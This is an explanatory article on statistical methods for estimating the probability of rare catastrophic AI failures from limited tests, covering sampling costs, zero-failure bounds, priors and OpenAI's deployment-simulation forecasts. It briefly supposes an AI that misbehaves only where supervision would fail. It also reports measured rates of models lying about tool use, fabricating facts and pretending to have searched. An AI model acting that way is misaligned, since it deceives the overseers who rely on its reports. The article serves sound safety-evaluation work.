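# Estimating the probability of rare catastrophic AI behaviour from few expensive tests

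## The quantity to be estimated and why rare failures are costly to measure

Rare-failure estimation is the branch of AI safety testing that deals with behaviour too rare to show up in an ordinary set of tests but harmful enough that its probability still matters. An evaluator can usually pay for hundreds or thousands of runs of a model that may handle billions of requests after release. Engineers who test aircraft collision-avoidance systems and self-driving cars face a similar gap, and several methods for dealing with it come from engineering. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) formally states the problem for language models, the programs that read and write text in products such as ChatGPT, and names it "low probability estimation". *Probabilistic Methods*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes the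 problem for a reason specific to AI. A system whose goal was to get round human supervision might misbehave only in the rare cases where the supervision was going to fail, and a small benchmark would miss those cases.

### Inputs, failures and integrated risk

An input is whatever the model receives, such as a question, a long conversation, or a task with files and tools attached. The output is the model's reply or the series of actions it takes. A failure is an output that meets a stated definition of the catastrophic behaviour, and a judge, either a person or another model, decides whether an output meets it. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* uses the example of an imaginary engineering assistant that reads a project description and suggests an action. In this example, a failure is a suggestion that would lead to large-scale harm, such as building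 a doomsday device. The Center reserves "catastrophic" for behaviour that must never occur in the real world, so a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian does not qualify.

The input distribution assigns each input the probability with which the evaluator assumes it will occur. Choosing it is a hard problem of its own, but once it is fixed the quantity of interest has an exact definition. Write $\pi(x)$ for the probability of input $x$, $f(x)$ for the chance that the model fails when it receives $x$, and $h(x)$ for the harm a failure on $x$ would do. The integrated risk is

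$$R = \int \pi(x)\, f(x)\, h(x)\, dx .$$

Text is discrete, so the integral for $R$ is strictly a sum with an enormous number of terms, written as an integral for convenience. If every failure counts as one, $h(x)=1$ everywhere and $R$ reduces to the failure probability, $p = \int \pi(x) f(x)\, dx$. Most work on language models estimates $p$.

The harm term can matter a great deal. Suppose 10% of a coding agent's tasks touch live systems, and it fails on those once in 100,000 runs. One task in 10,000 lets it change its own permissions, and it fails on those once in 100 runs. Each kind of task adds one in a million to $p$. But if a failure involving permissions does a thousand times as much harm, permissions tasks account for 99.9% of $R$, and a test suite that mirrors ordinary traffic will contain hardly any of them.

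The prior is the set of probabilities an evaluator assigns to the possible values of an unknown quantity before testing, and the posterior is those probabilities updated with the test results. Suppose an evaluator thinks that failure rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 are equally likely, then sees one failure in 100 runs. That result is about four times as probable under the higher rate, so the posterior puts roughly 80% on 1 in 100. With few tests, or tests that nearly all come out the same way, the posterior stays close to the prior, so a bad prior distorts the estimate more.

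### Two ways for a failure to be rare

Because $p$ is an average, it doesn't show how failures are distributed across inputs. A model that always fails on one input in a million and never on the rest has $p = 10^{-6}$, but so does a model that has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each run, whatever the input.

Wu and Hilton studied the case where failures are rare only because the inputs that cause them are rare. They had small language models always produce the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), so the same input always gave the same output and $f(x)$ was either 0 or 1. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, held the input fixed and studied rare outputs. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no jailbreak (wording meant to defeat the model's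 training). When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Those larger figures call for some caution because an automated judge graded the answers. Even if every answer were harmless, a judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would produce at least one false alarm on about 63% of the requests. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. Still, the basic finding that a refusal on one run does not mean $f(x)=0$ seems safe.

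Real models show both kinds of rarity. When the same researchers had another model reword the requests without adversarial intent, the estimated chance of a harmful answer often changed by orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance rose from about one in a million on the original wording to 0.19 on the worst of 25 rewrites. So $f(x)$ can be tiny at one input and large at a close paraphrase, which is a problem for any method that infers one from the other.

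The arrangement also decides what a rerun is worth. If the evaluator draws $m$ inputs and runs each one $k$ times, the variance of the resulting estimate of $p$ is

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\operatorname{Var}[f(x)] + \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)(1-f(x))\big]}{k}\right).$$

The first term comes from differences between inputs and the second from randomness between runs of the same input. For the model that always fails on one input in a million, the second term is zero and reruns add no information. For the model that fails anywhere once in a million runs, the first term is zero and a rerun is as informative as a new input. With $k=1$ the two terms add up to $p(1-p)$ for both models, so an evaluator who runs each input once cannot tell them apart. The models call for different responses, though, because the first fails only on a small set of inputs. Developers may be able to find and patch those inputs,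 but users can also find and share them, which changes the input distribution and raises $p$.

### The arithmetic of scale

Suppose a model fails once per million queries and receives a million queries a day. The expected number of failures is one per day. The chance of at least one on a given day is a different number:

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-1} \approx 63\%.$$

People often run the two together. Angell and colleagues use this very example and approximate the left-hand side by $np = 1$, which is the expected count; the approximation holds only when $np$ is small. Over a week the chance of at least one failure reaches 99.9%. (The expected count needs no assumption about how queries relate to one another. The chance of at least one assumes independent queries, and would be lower if failures came in clusters.)

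A million queries a day is modest compared with ChatGPT's traffic, which United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts at about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, from more than 700 million weekly users. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports that OpenAI counted more than a billion active users by July 2026. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about 2,500 times a day. To keep the chance of any failure in a year below 10%, $p$ would have to be around $10^{-13}$.

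Against this, evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out. They call $f(x)$ the elicitation probability of a query, and they distinguish the risk from the single worst query in a deployment from the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of the $n$ queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each once:

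$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-f(x_i)\big).$$

The aggregate risk can be high when no individual query looks dangerous, because many small chances compound.

### What direct sampling costs

The obvious way to estimate $p$ is direct sampling: draw $n$ inputs from the input distribution, run the model on each, count the failures and divide by $n$. Each run contributes a 1 with probability $p$ and a 0 otherwise, which has variance $p(1-p)$. The average of $n$ independent runs has variance $p(1-p)/n$. Taking the square root and dividing by $p$ gives the relative error,

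$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}} .$$

Relative error is the right measure here because an absolute error of 0.001 is small when $p$ is one half, but is 100 times $p$ when $p$ is $10^{-5}$. *Safe Start* (2026), a paper on making decisions under extreme risks, therefore counts an estimate as good only if its error is at most a set fraction of $p$.

The product $np$ is the expected number of failures, so precision depends on the number of runs only through the number of failures they produce. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures. *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) gives the formula solved for the number of runs, $n \approx 1/(p\,\delta^2)$, where $\delta$ is the target relative error. With $p = 10^{-5}$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the evaluator needs about $10^7$ runs.

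Ten million agent tests are too expensive to run, although ten million short chat replies may be affordable. If one test gives an agent a long task in a simulated company network and costs 50 dollars to run and grade (an invented price), ten million tests would cost 500 million dollars.

| Failure probability | Runs for 10% relative error | Cost | Runs for 50% relative error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
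| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 5 million dollars | 4,000 | 200,000 dollars |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 50 million dollars | 40,000 | 2 million dollars |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 500 million dollars | 400,000 | 20 million dollars |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 million | 5 billion dollars | 4 million | 200 million dollars |

Settling for a much rougher answer helps, but only by a factor of 25.

Suppose an evaluator has a realistic test budget of 1,000 runs, or 50,000 dollars, and the true $p$ is $10^{-5}$. With 99% probability, no run fails and the estimate is zero. In nearly all the remaining cases, one run fails and the estimate is 0.001, which is a hundred times too high. Direct sampling is unbiased, meaning that the estimates average out to the true value over many repetitions, but no single estimate here can be close to it. Wu and Hilton note that when $p$ is far below $1/n$, the estimate is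 almost always zero, whether $p$ is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$. A set of tests with no failures does put an upper limit on $p$, but it doesn't show how far below that limit $p$ is.

Researchers who need a trustworthy reference value for a rare failure have to do a very large number of runs. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) used 1,048,576 samples to establish a reference probability of $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$, which corresponds to 13 failures and a relative error of about 28%. Wu and Hilton used $2^{32}$ runs, some 4.3 billion, to get ground truth for probabilities down to $10^{-9}$. At that probability, even this many runs would be expected to produce only four or five failures. They could do so many runs because their models had at most four layers and each run produced a single token.

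OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) is probably the largest published exercise of this kind by a frontier AI developer. The company took real conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had the new model write a replacement. It analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four deployments, and it says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. At 2.5 billion messages a day, the same rate per message would mean 250 failures daily.

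The formula also covers only the error due to chance. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper on the OpenAI work by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that the worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. The forecast was 1.7 cases of a behaviour per 100,000 turns, and the actual rate was 35.2. The paper attributes most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which more samples would not have fixed.

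### Finding a failure and estimating its probability

Much safety testing aims instead to find failures. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) separate three tasks for systems such as cars and aircraft. Falsification looks for any input that makes the system fail. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failing input with the highest probability $\pi(x)$. Failure probability estimation computes $p$, which is the task they connect with acceptance and certification.

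A single example is enough for falsification because it shows that failure is possible, but it gives almost no information about how large $p$ is. If a red team (people or programs used to attack the model) breaks it with 40 of 1,000 handcrafted prompts, the failure rate on that team's prompts is 4%. Converting this to a rate for ordinary users would require knowing how much more often the team produces bad inputs than users do. The Alignment Research Center suggests treating the red team as a process for generating inputs. The team's chance of success per attempt is then a well-defined probability, which may be above zero even if the team has never succeeded.

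*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that estimation achieves all three tasks, because the search for $p$ turns up failures and the most likely of them is then easy to identify. This is true of methods that work by locating failures, but not of every method. The Center gives the example of a detector that fires only when an action is extreme in 20 directions at once. If the internal features behind each direction are active 1% of the time, independently, the probability is $(1/100)^{20} = 10^{-40}$, which can be calculated without finding a failing input. However, this result depends on the features being independent. If all 20 always occurred together, the probability would be 1 in 100.

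### What a cheaper method has to add

Two models could give identical, harmless results on all 1,000 tested inputs and differ on every other input. A list of passed tests can't rule this out, so a method that needs fewer runs than direct sampling must use information beyond that list.

An estimation method may assume that results on tested inputs help predict results on untested ones. *Bayesian Safety Validation* does this with a surrogate, a low-compute statistical model that predicts the results of tests not yet run. This can greatly reduce the number of tests needed if failures cluster in the input space, but the Phi-4 rewrites suggest that they may not for language models.

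Another option is to give each run a severity score that measures how close it came to failure. In aviation, the score can be based on the distance by which two aircraft missed each other, so that a pass at 600 feet scores higher than one at five miles, although both are safe. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, score how severely a model's response overuses computing resources and work up through progressively worse responses. They report probabilities from as few as 200 evaluations. However, these probabilities apply to a prompt distribution that their own method constructs, and resource use is easier to put on a scale than behaviour such as deceiving an overseer.

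The evaluator can instead sample failures more often and then correct for the oversampling. Angell and colleagues build an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity, sample from it, and reweight the results to match the original model. This method needs access to the model's weights, and it matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. If the same reduction carried over to the 50-dollar agent test at $p = 10^{-5}$, even 20 times fewer samples would mean 500,000 runs, costing 25 million dollars.

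## What a run of tests without failures can show

When no test fails, direct sampling gives an estimate of zero for $p$, but $p$ may still be above zero. The result is evidence against large values of $p$, and a short calculation shows how large $p$ could plausibly be.

### The upper limit after n clean tests

If each run is an independent draw from the input distribution, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. This chance shrinks as $p$ grows, and the usual 95% upper limit $p_u$ is the value of $p$ at which it has shrunk to 5%:

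$$(1-p_u)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_u = 1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

If $p$ were larger than $p_u$, at least one failure would have turned up more than 95% of the time. Taking logarithms of $(1-p_u)^n = 0.05$ gives $\ln(1-p_u) = \ln(0.05)/n \approx -2.996/n$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p_u \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication in a sample of more than 30 patients. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

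| Clean runs | Exact 95% limit, failures per million runs | Rule of three | Cost at 50 dollars a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14,867 | 15,000 | 10,000 dollars |
| 1,000 | 2,991 | 3,000 | 50,000 dollars |
| 10,000 | 299.5 | 300 | 500,000 dollars |
| 3 million | 0.9986 | 1 | 150 million dollars |

The approximation is very accurate, but the limits are weak. A service that handles 2.5 billion messages a day could pass 1,000 tests and still fail about 7.5 million times a day without exceeding the 95% limit.

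The exact limit is the upper end of a Clopper-Pearson interval, which can also be calculated when some runs fail. With $k$ failures, the upper limit is the $p$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a 5% chance. One failure in 1,000 runs raises the limit from about 3.0 to 4.7 per thousand. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) point out in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* that the rule of three comes from the one-sided interval. Software often returns a two-sided interval instead, with 2.5% in each tail. When no run fails, its upper end is about $3.7/n$, so two evaluators with identical results can report limits 23% apart.

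### Why the usual error bars fail

Many evaluation reports use a different formula. The central limit theorem says that averages of many independent results are approximately normally distributed, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using it to put a standard error on every score. For a failure rate $\hat p$ observed in $n$ runs, the 95% interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}.$$

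With no failures, $\hat p = 0$ and the interval has zero width. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results many times, also gives an interval of zero width, because every resample of a thousand zeros contains only zeros.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these intervals on simulated evaluations. They drew the true success rate uniformly between 0 and 1, and found that nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. Most of those success rates were far from 0 and 1, and coverage is much worse for rare failures. With $p = 10^{-4}$ and 1,000 runs, about 90% of evaluations produce no failures, and the interval then runs from zero to zero and misses the true value. Miller's recommendation assumes a large number of questions. A thousand is plenty for an accuracy of 70%, but for rare failures the interval's reliability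 depends on the expected number of failures, $np$, which here is only 0.1.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which still has a nonzero width when no failures are observed. They consider the exact Clopper-Pearson interval too wide in general. With zero failures, however, its two-sided upper limit is about $3.7/n$, slightly below the Wilson limit of about $3.84/n$, so an evaluator who has seen no failures can use the exact limit without getting a looser bound.

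### What the prior contributes

A 95% confidence limit describes how often the procedure would give a limit above $p$ over many repetitions. It doesn't mean that $p$ has a 95% chance of being below the limit we calculated. That claim would need a prior, and a convenient prior for a probability is the Beta distribution, with density proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. After $r$ failures in $n$ runs, a Beta$(a,b)$ prior becomes a Beta$(a+r,\ b+n-r)$ posterior, so the prior acts like $a$ failures in $a+b$ imaginary earlier tests.

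The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every value of $p$ as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is another common choice for an evaluator who claims no prior knowledge of $p$. An evaluator who already expects failures to be rare might use Beta(1, 9,999), which has a mean of one in 10,000. For each prior, the table gives the number of failures per million runs that $p$ has a 95% chance of being below.

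| Clean runs | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior | Prior expecting rare failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 950,000 | 993,844 | 300 |
| 200 | 14,794 | 9,546 | 294 |
| 1,000 | 2,988 | 1,918 | 272 |
| 10,000 | 299.5 | 192.0 | 149.8 |
| 3 million | 0.9986 | 0.640 | 0.995 |

The uniform prior gives nearly the same upper limit on the failure rate as the rule of three. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the rare-failure prior gives a limit 11 times lower, but almost all of that difference comes from the prior. Its limit was already 300 failures per million runs before testing began, and the 1,000 runs lowered it by 9%.

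By 3 million runs, the limits from the rare-failure prior and the uniform prior agree, but the Jeffreys limit is still 36% lower. This is because $b$ is added to $n$ and eventually stops mattering, while $a$ is added to the number of failures, which is still zero. Until a failure occurs, the posterior mean is $a/(a+b+n)$, which is nearly proportional to $a$, the number of imaginary failures the prior assumes.

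Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much a prior can lower the limit. In their example, a new contrast agent, a chemical given before an X-ray, caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives a limit of 1.8%. A prior based on the old agent's known risk of 0.15% reduced the limit to 0.11%, sixteen times lower, although the prior was worth only 28 imaginary patients ($a = 0.042$). They also object to the "ignorant" priors, which put half their probability on $p$ above 0.5. No one thinks a rate that high is so likely for a contrast agent's serious reactions, or for a safety-trained model's catastrophic failures.

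An evaluator usually cares about what happens after release, and the posterior gives that too. With a uniform prior, the chance that the next $m$ runs are all clean after $n$ clean tests is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the chance of no failures is about 0.1% over the next million queries and about one half over a second batch of 1,000. Tuyl and colleagues explain that the 3 in the rule of three limits the expected number of failures in such a second batch, and the actual number varies around the expected one. They therefore call it a mistake to read the rule as a promise of at most three failures, as people sometimes do. They put the confidence in "at most three" at between 87.5% and 93.75%, and suggest "at most four" instead.

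### Repeating a prompt and testing a new one

All these limits assume $n$ independent draws from the input distribution, and 1,000 runs of one prompt don't meet that assumption. If none of those runs fails, they put an upper limit of about 0.003 on $f(x)$ for that prompt, but they don't test its paraphrases. The Phi-4 rewrites showed how much $f(x)$ can differ between paraphrases.

Running each prompt more than once reduces the within-prompt part of the variance, $W = \mathbb{E}[f(x)(1-f(x))]$, but not the between-prompt part, $B = \operatorname{Var}[f(x)]$. In Miller's example, $f(x)$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $B = 1/12$ and $W = 1/6$. Compared with one run per prompt, two runs then cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

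That calculation suits someone with a fixed set of questions. If the test budget fixes the total number of runs $N$ instead, there are $N/k$ prompts and the variance is

$$\frac{kB + W}{N},$$

which is smallest at $k=1$. At equal cost, a repeat is never better than a new prompt for estimating $p$.

For agents, building a new task often costs more than running an existing one again, since someone has to create the task and its simulated environment. If building a task costs $c$ and each run costs $r$, the variance for a given spend is lowest with $k = \sqrt{cW/(rB)}$ runs per task. If a task costs 2,000 dollars to build and 50 dollars to run, and $B = W$, $k$ is about six. But if failures depend entirely on the input, one run per task is enough, however much the task cost to build.

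We can't tell which case applies from tests without failures, because the estimates of $B$ and $W$ are then both zero. Suppose 100 prompts with ten runs each produce no failures. If every prompt has the same chance of failure, the runs count as 1,000 tests and the limit is 0.003. The limit rises to 0.03 if each prompt either always fails or never does, because the runs then count as only 100 tests. Counting prompts is the safe option because the limit of 0.03 holds however the failures are arranged. $p$ can't exceed the chance that a random prompt fails at least once in ten runs, and 100 prompts without a failure limit that chance to 0.03.

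Prompts that resemble each other can also provide less evidence than the same number of independent prompts. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, as if the test had about a ninth as many questions. A thousand prompts written from 20 templates may likewise provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent prompts.

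Some recent evidence seems to favour repeats. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that variation within prompts is typically larger than variation between them. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the choice of questions usually contributed less than half as much standard error as the models' randomness. However, Wang measured differences between two models answering the same questions, which cancels out much of the variation in difficulty. That variation remains when estimating a single model's failure probability.

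Repeating prompts makes sense when the question is about those particular prompts. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a Beta distribution to estimate the probability that the model behaves as desired on each prompt in a fixed benchmark, and update it after each run of that prompt. They estimate how many prompts have a probability above some threshold, such as 0.95. Each new run goes to the prompt where it is expected to reduce the variance of that number the most, so the method stops running prompts that are already clearly above or below the threshold.

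This method needed 43–44% fewer runs than cycling through all the prompts in turn on two agent benchmarks, and over 50% fewer on MT-Bench, which compares chat answers. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, it saved 54–84% at thresholds of 0.8 or below. It saved nothing at 0.95, because the model refused nearly every prompt and all of those prompts still needed checking. The savings differ because a higher threshold takes more clean runs to confirm. With a uniform prior, it takes 13 straight refusals to be 95% sure that a prompt's refusal rate is above 0.8, and 58 to be as sure that it is above 0.95. For a failure chance below one in 1,000, it takes about 3,000 clean runs on each prompt, whatever the order of testing.

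The method also treats prompts as independent, so a failure on one prompt doesn't raise the estimate for a paraphrase of it. The result applies only to the prompts in the benchmark.

### The 1993 argument against ultra-high reliability claims

Software engineers met these limits long before language models. A commonly quoted requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined how far failure-free testing could support such a claim. They assumed a constant but unknown failure rate and a flat prior on it. After $t_0$ hours without failure, the chance of surviving another $t$ hours is then $t_0/(t_0+t)$, the continuous version of the formula for clean runs. The system therefore has a one-half chance of surviving another $t_0$ hours. An evaluator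 with no other evidence would have to observe $10^9$ failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, to conclude that the median time to the first failure is another $10^9$ hours.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion using classical statistics in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour flight implies a mean time to failure of about $10^{10}$ hours. On average, the first failure would take over a million years to appear with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

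Extrapolating from earlier failures may not avoid the need for extremely long tests. Reliability growth models fit a curve to a program's failure rate as programmers remove bugs, then extrapolate it. For one program, the curve implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target failure rate, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Even this estimate assumes that the curve holds at failure rates far below any that had been observed.

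Part of the argument doesn't apply to language models. An evaluator can run thousands of copies at once, so elapsed time matters less, but the number of runs and their total cost stay the same. Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. For a system that gets one input a month and takes a tenth of a second per test, they calculate a test time of 16 days for the same flight target. An agent that makes a few hundred high-stakes decisions a year might qualify if each test were cheap, but a chat service that handles billions of messages a day would not.

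In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini wrote that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the simulation is faithful and whether the check on each output is right. OpenAI's deployment simulation had the first problem. Littlewood and Strigini also wrote that the strongest claim anyone can support depends on the system and the evidence available about it. They rejected a common reading of their earlier paper, that no one can ever support a claim beyond $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$.

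### What prior evidence would have to be

Littlewood and Strigini accept that nobody tests a system in complete ignorance, and they calculated how much prior belief a strong claim needs. Suppose the requirement is a median of a million hours to failure, and the system runs for 1,000 hours without failing. To end up 50% confident that the system will survive a million hours, an observer had to start at 45.8% in one of their examples and 49.9% in another, so the test added very little confidence.

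To claim with 95% probability that the failure probability $p$ is below one in a million after 1,000 clean tests, an evaluator with a Beta$(1,b)$ prior needs that prior to be equivalent to about 2.99 million clean tests. The evidence for such a prior would have to concern the same kind of failure, under similar use, in systems similar enough for their record to apply to the one being tested.

The operating record of an earlier version is an obvious source for a prior. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes using an older model's results as the prior for a newer one, and its algorithm gives each old result the same weight as a new one. The paper uses simulated coin tosses to illustrate how this helps when ranking models. The proposal is much riskier for catastrophic failures, because ten million clean runs of the old model would give the new one a very low estimated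 failure probability before anyone had tested it. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no accepted measure of similarity for software, and that a single bad fix can do unlimited damage to reliability. Retraining a model seems no safer than editing a program.

A developer's track record is weaker evidence than one might expect. If all ten earlier products met the target, and the evaluator started with no opinion about the development method, the probability that the next product will meet it is $(10+1)/(10+2)$, or 92%. Mathematical proof could provide stronger evidence, but it applies to a formal description of the system and its environment, and that description can be wrong.

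In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini put more weight on evidence that a system has no relevant fault, and they call the probability of this the probability of perfection. Such evidence can make a short test far more informative, depending on how often the evaluator thinks an imperfect system would fail. Suppose the evaluator is 90% sure that failure is impossible and then sees 1,000 clean runs. If the other 10% is spread evenly over all values of $p$, the chance of any failure in the next million runs drops to about 0.01%. If that 10% is all assigned to a $p$ of one in a million, the chance is 6.3%, practically what it was before testing. Conservative Bayesian inference handles this dependence on the prior by assuming the worst prior that fits the few beliefs an evaluator can defend. The evaluator also has to defend the 90%, which would be hard for harmful answers in general, given how often repeated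 sampling drew apparently harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B.

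## Choosing the inputs and deciding what counts as a failure

The limits above apply only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, and only to failures that the judge can detect. A failure probability therefore depends on the model, the input distribution and the judge, and changing any one of them can change it a great deal.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4 show how much the choice of inputs affects the measured failure rate. The company tests its models on "Challenging Prompts", real user prompts that led earlier models to misbehave, and also measures failure rates in ordinary ChatGPT traffic. According to Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.4 produced disallowed violent content on 16.9% of the challenging prompts in that category and in 13.7 of every 100,000 replies to users. The first rate is more than 1,200 times the second. For sexual content the ratio was about 60. For help with non-violent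 crime, the model never failed on the challenging prompts but failed 11.4 times per 100,000 replies in real use, so no fixed factor converts one set of rates into the other.

### Ways to specify the inputs

An evaluator with access to real traffic can replay it, giving recorded conversations to the new model and grading its replies. A randomly chosen record is already a draw from $\pi(x)$, so nobody has to write that distribution down, and the records contain odd requests that no test author would have thought of. Replay misses uses that don't exist yet, such as those a new tool will make possible, and whatever the developer leaves out of the log. OpenAI's replays of ChatGPT excluded business customers on its Enterprise plan, software that calls the model directly, its coding product Codex, and any conversation with a file attached. Those exclusions probably cover much of the high-stakes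 work that people give to agents.

A parameterised template is a fixed text with blanks, such as an arithmetic problem with the numbers missing, or an agent task in which the evaluator varies the files, the permissions and the wording of the instructions. The evaluator assigns a probability to each way of filling the blanks, so they know $\pi(x)$ exactly and can easily see which blanks make failures more likely. But even a million runs of one template without a failure are no evidence about requests with a different structure.

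Language models can produce more varied inputs from a similar starting point. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a simulator that infers likely use cases, user profiles and courses of conversation from a customer-service agent's description and tool definitions. For every version tested, the simulated conversations resembled real ones more closely than off-topic conversations did, but they were substantially longer than real ones, in both words and turns. An agent that tends to go wrong late in a long conversation would therefore look worse in this simulator than in use, and an agent that mishandles short, vague requests might look better.

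An evaluator can also start from a large pool of prompts and compute an embedding for each one, which is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This gives the pool the geometry that a surrogate needs. *SCARCE* (2026) uses learned representations to build the intermediate stages of a rare-event simulation. The estimate still covers only the pool, and if the pool contains no failing prompt, even the best method will return zero. Prompts with similar embeddings may also not produce similar behaviour. The Phi-4 rewrites presumably had embeddings close to the original's, yet the worst of them was about 190,000 times as likely as the original to get a harmful answer.

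Finally, a generator can map random numbers to prompts, as Eshra and colleagues do. Anyone with the generator can reproduce the distribution exactly, and a small change in the numbers usually gives a related prompt, which suits methods that search in small steps. However, the prompts don't have to resemble anything a user would write, and a different generator gives different probabilities for the same model. Eshra and colleagues say their probabilities are reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often a behaviour occurs in deployment.

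These approaches can be combined. If the evaluator divides the inputs into groups, with a share $w_k$ of real traffic in group $k$ and a failure probability $p_k$ within it, then

$$p = \sum_k w_k\, p_k .$$

In the coding-agent example, one task in 10,000 let the agent change its own permissions. A replay of 50,000 tasks would contain about five such tasks. The evaluator could instead write a template for permissions tasks, run it a thousand times to estimate $p_k$, and use the traffic log only for the share $w_k$. The weak point is then $w_k$, because if it is off by a factor of five, so is the group's estimated contribution to the risk.

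### OpenAI's deployment simulation

The best-documented test of replay is OpenAI's deployment simulation, in which the candidate model answered user messages picked at random from recent conversations. Graders built on GPT-5 Thinking checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of disallowed content, and most of the rest were forms of dishonesty, such as lying about tool use. The researchers used the share of replies flagged as their forecast for real traffic. After release, they ran the same graders on that traffic and compared the two rates.

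About 700,000 of the roughly 1.3 million conversations came from the deployment of GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The team made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcomes. It registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the second set.

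OpenAI gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast is 15 or 6.7. The rates in the paper give the same median for GPT-5.4 alone. Some of them, per 100,000 replies, are:

| Behaviour | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate | Rate for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
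| Fabricating facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 12.6 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

Calculator hacking, the behaviour behind the 21-fold error, is when a model uses the browser tool as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own traffic so that they could separate errors caused by the artificial environment from errors caused by changes in what users ask. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect environment.

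The forecast was too low by more than a factor of 1.5 in nine of the 20 categories, and it was never too high by that much. The median does not show this pattern, which matters for safety.

The simulation's average score was no better than that of a forecast that simply reused GPT-5.2's rates for GPT-5.4 (p = 0.66), although the simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories. It helped more when rates changed, and was closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Over three releases, it also predicted the direction of 12 of 13 such changes in disallowed content, compared with 7 of 13 for the challenging prompts.

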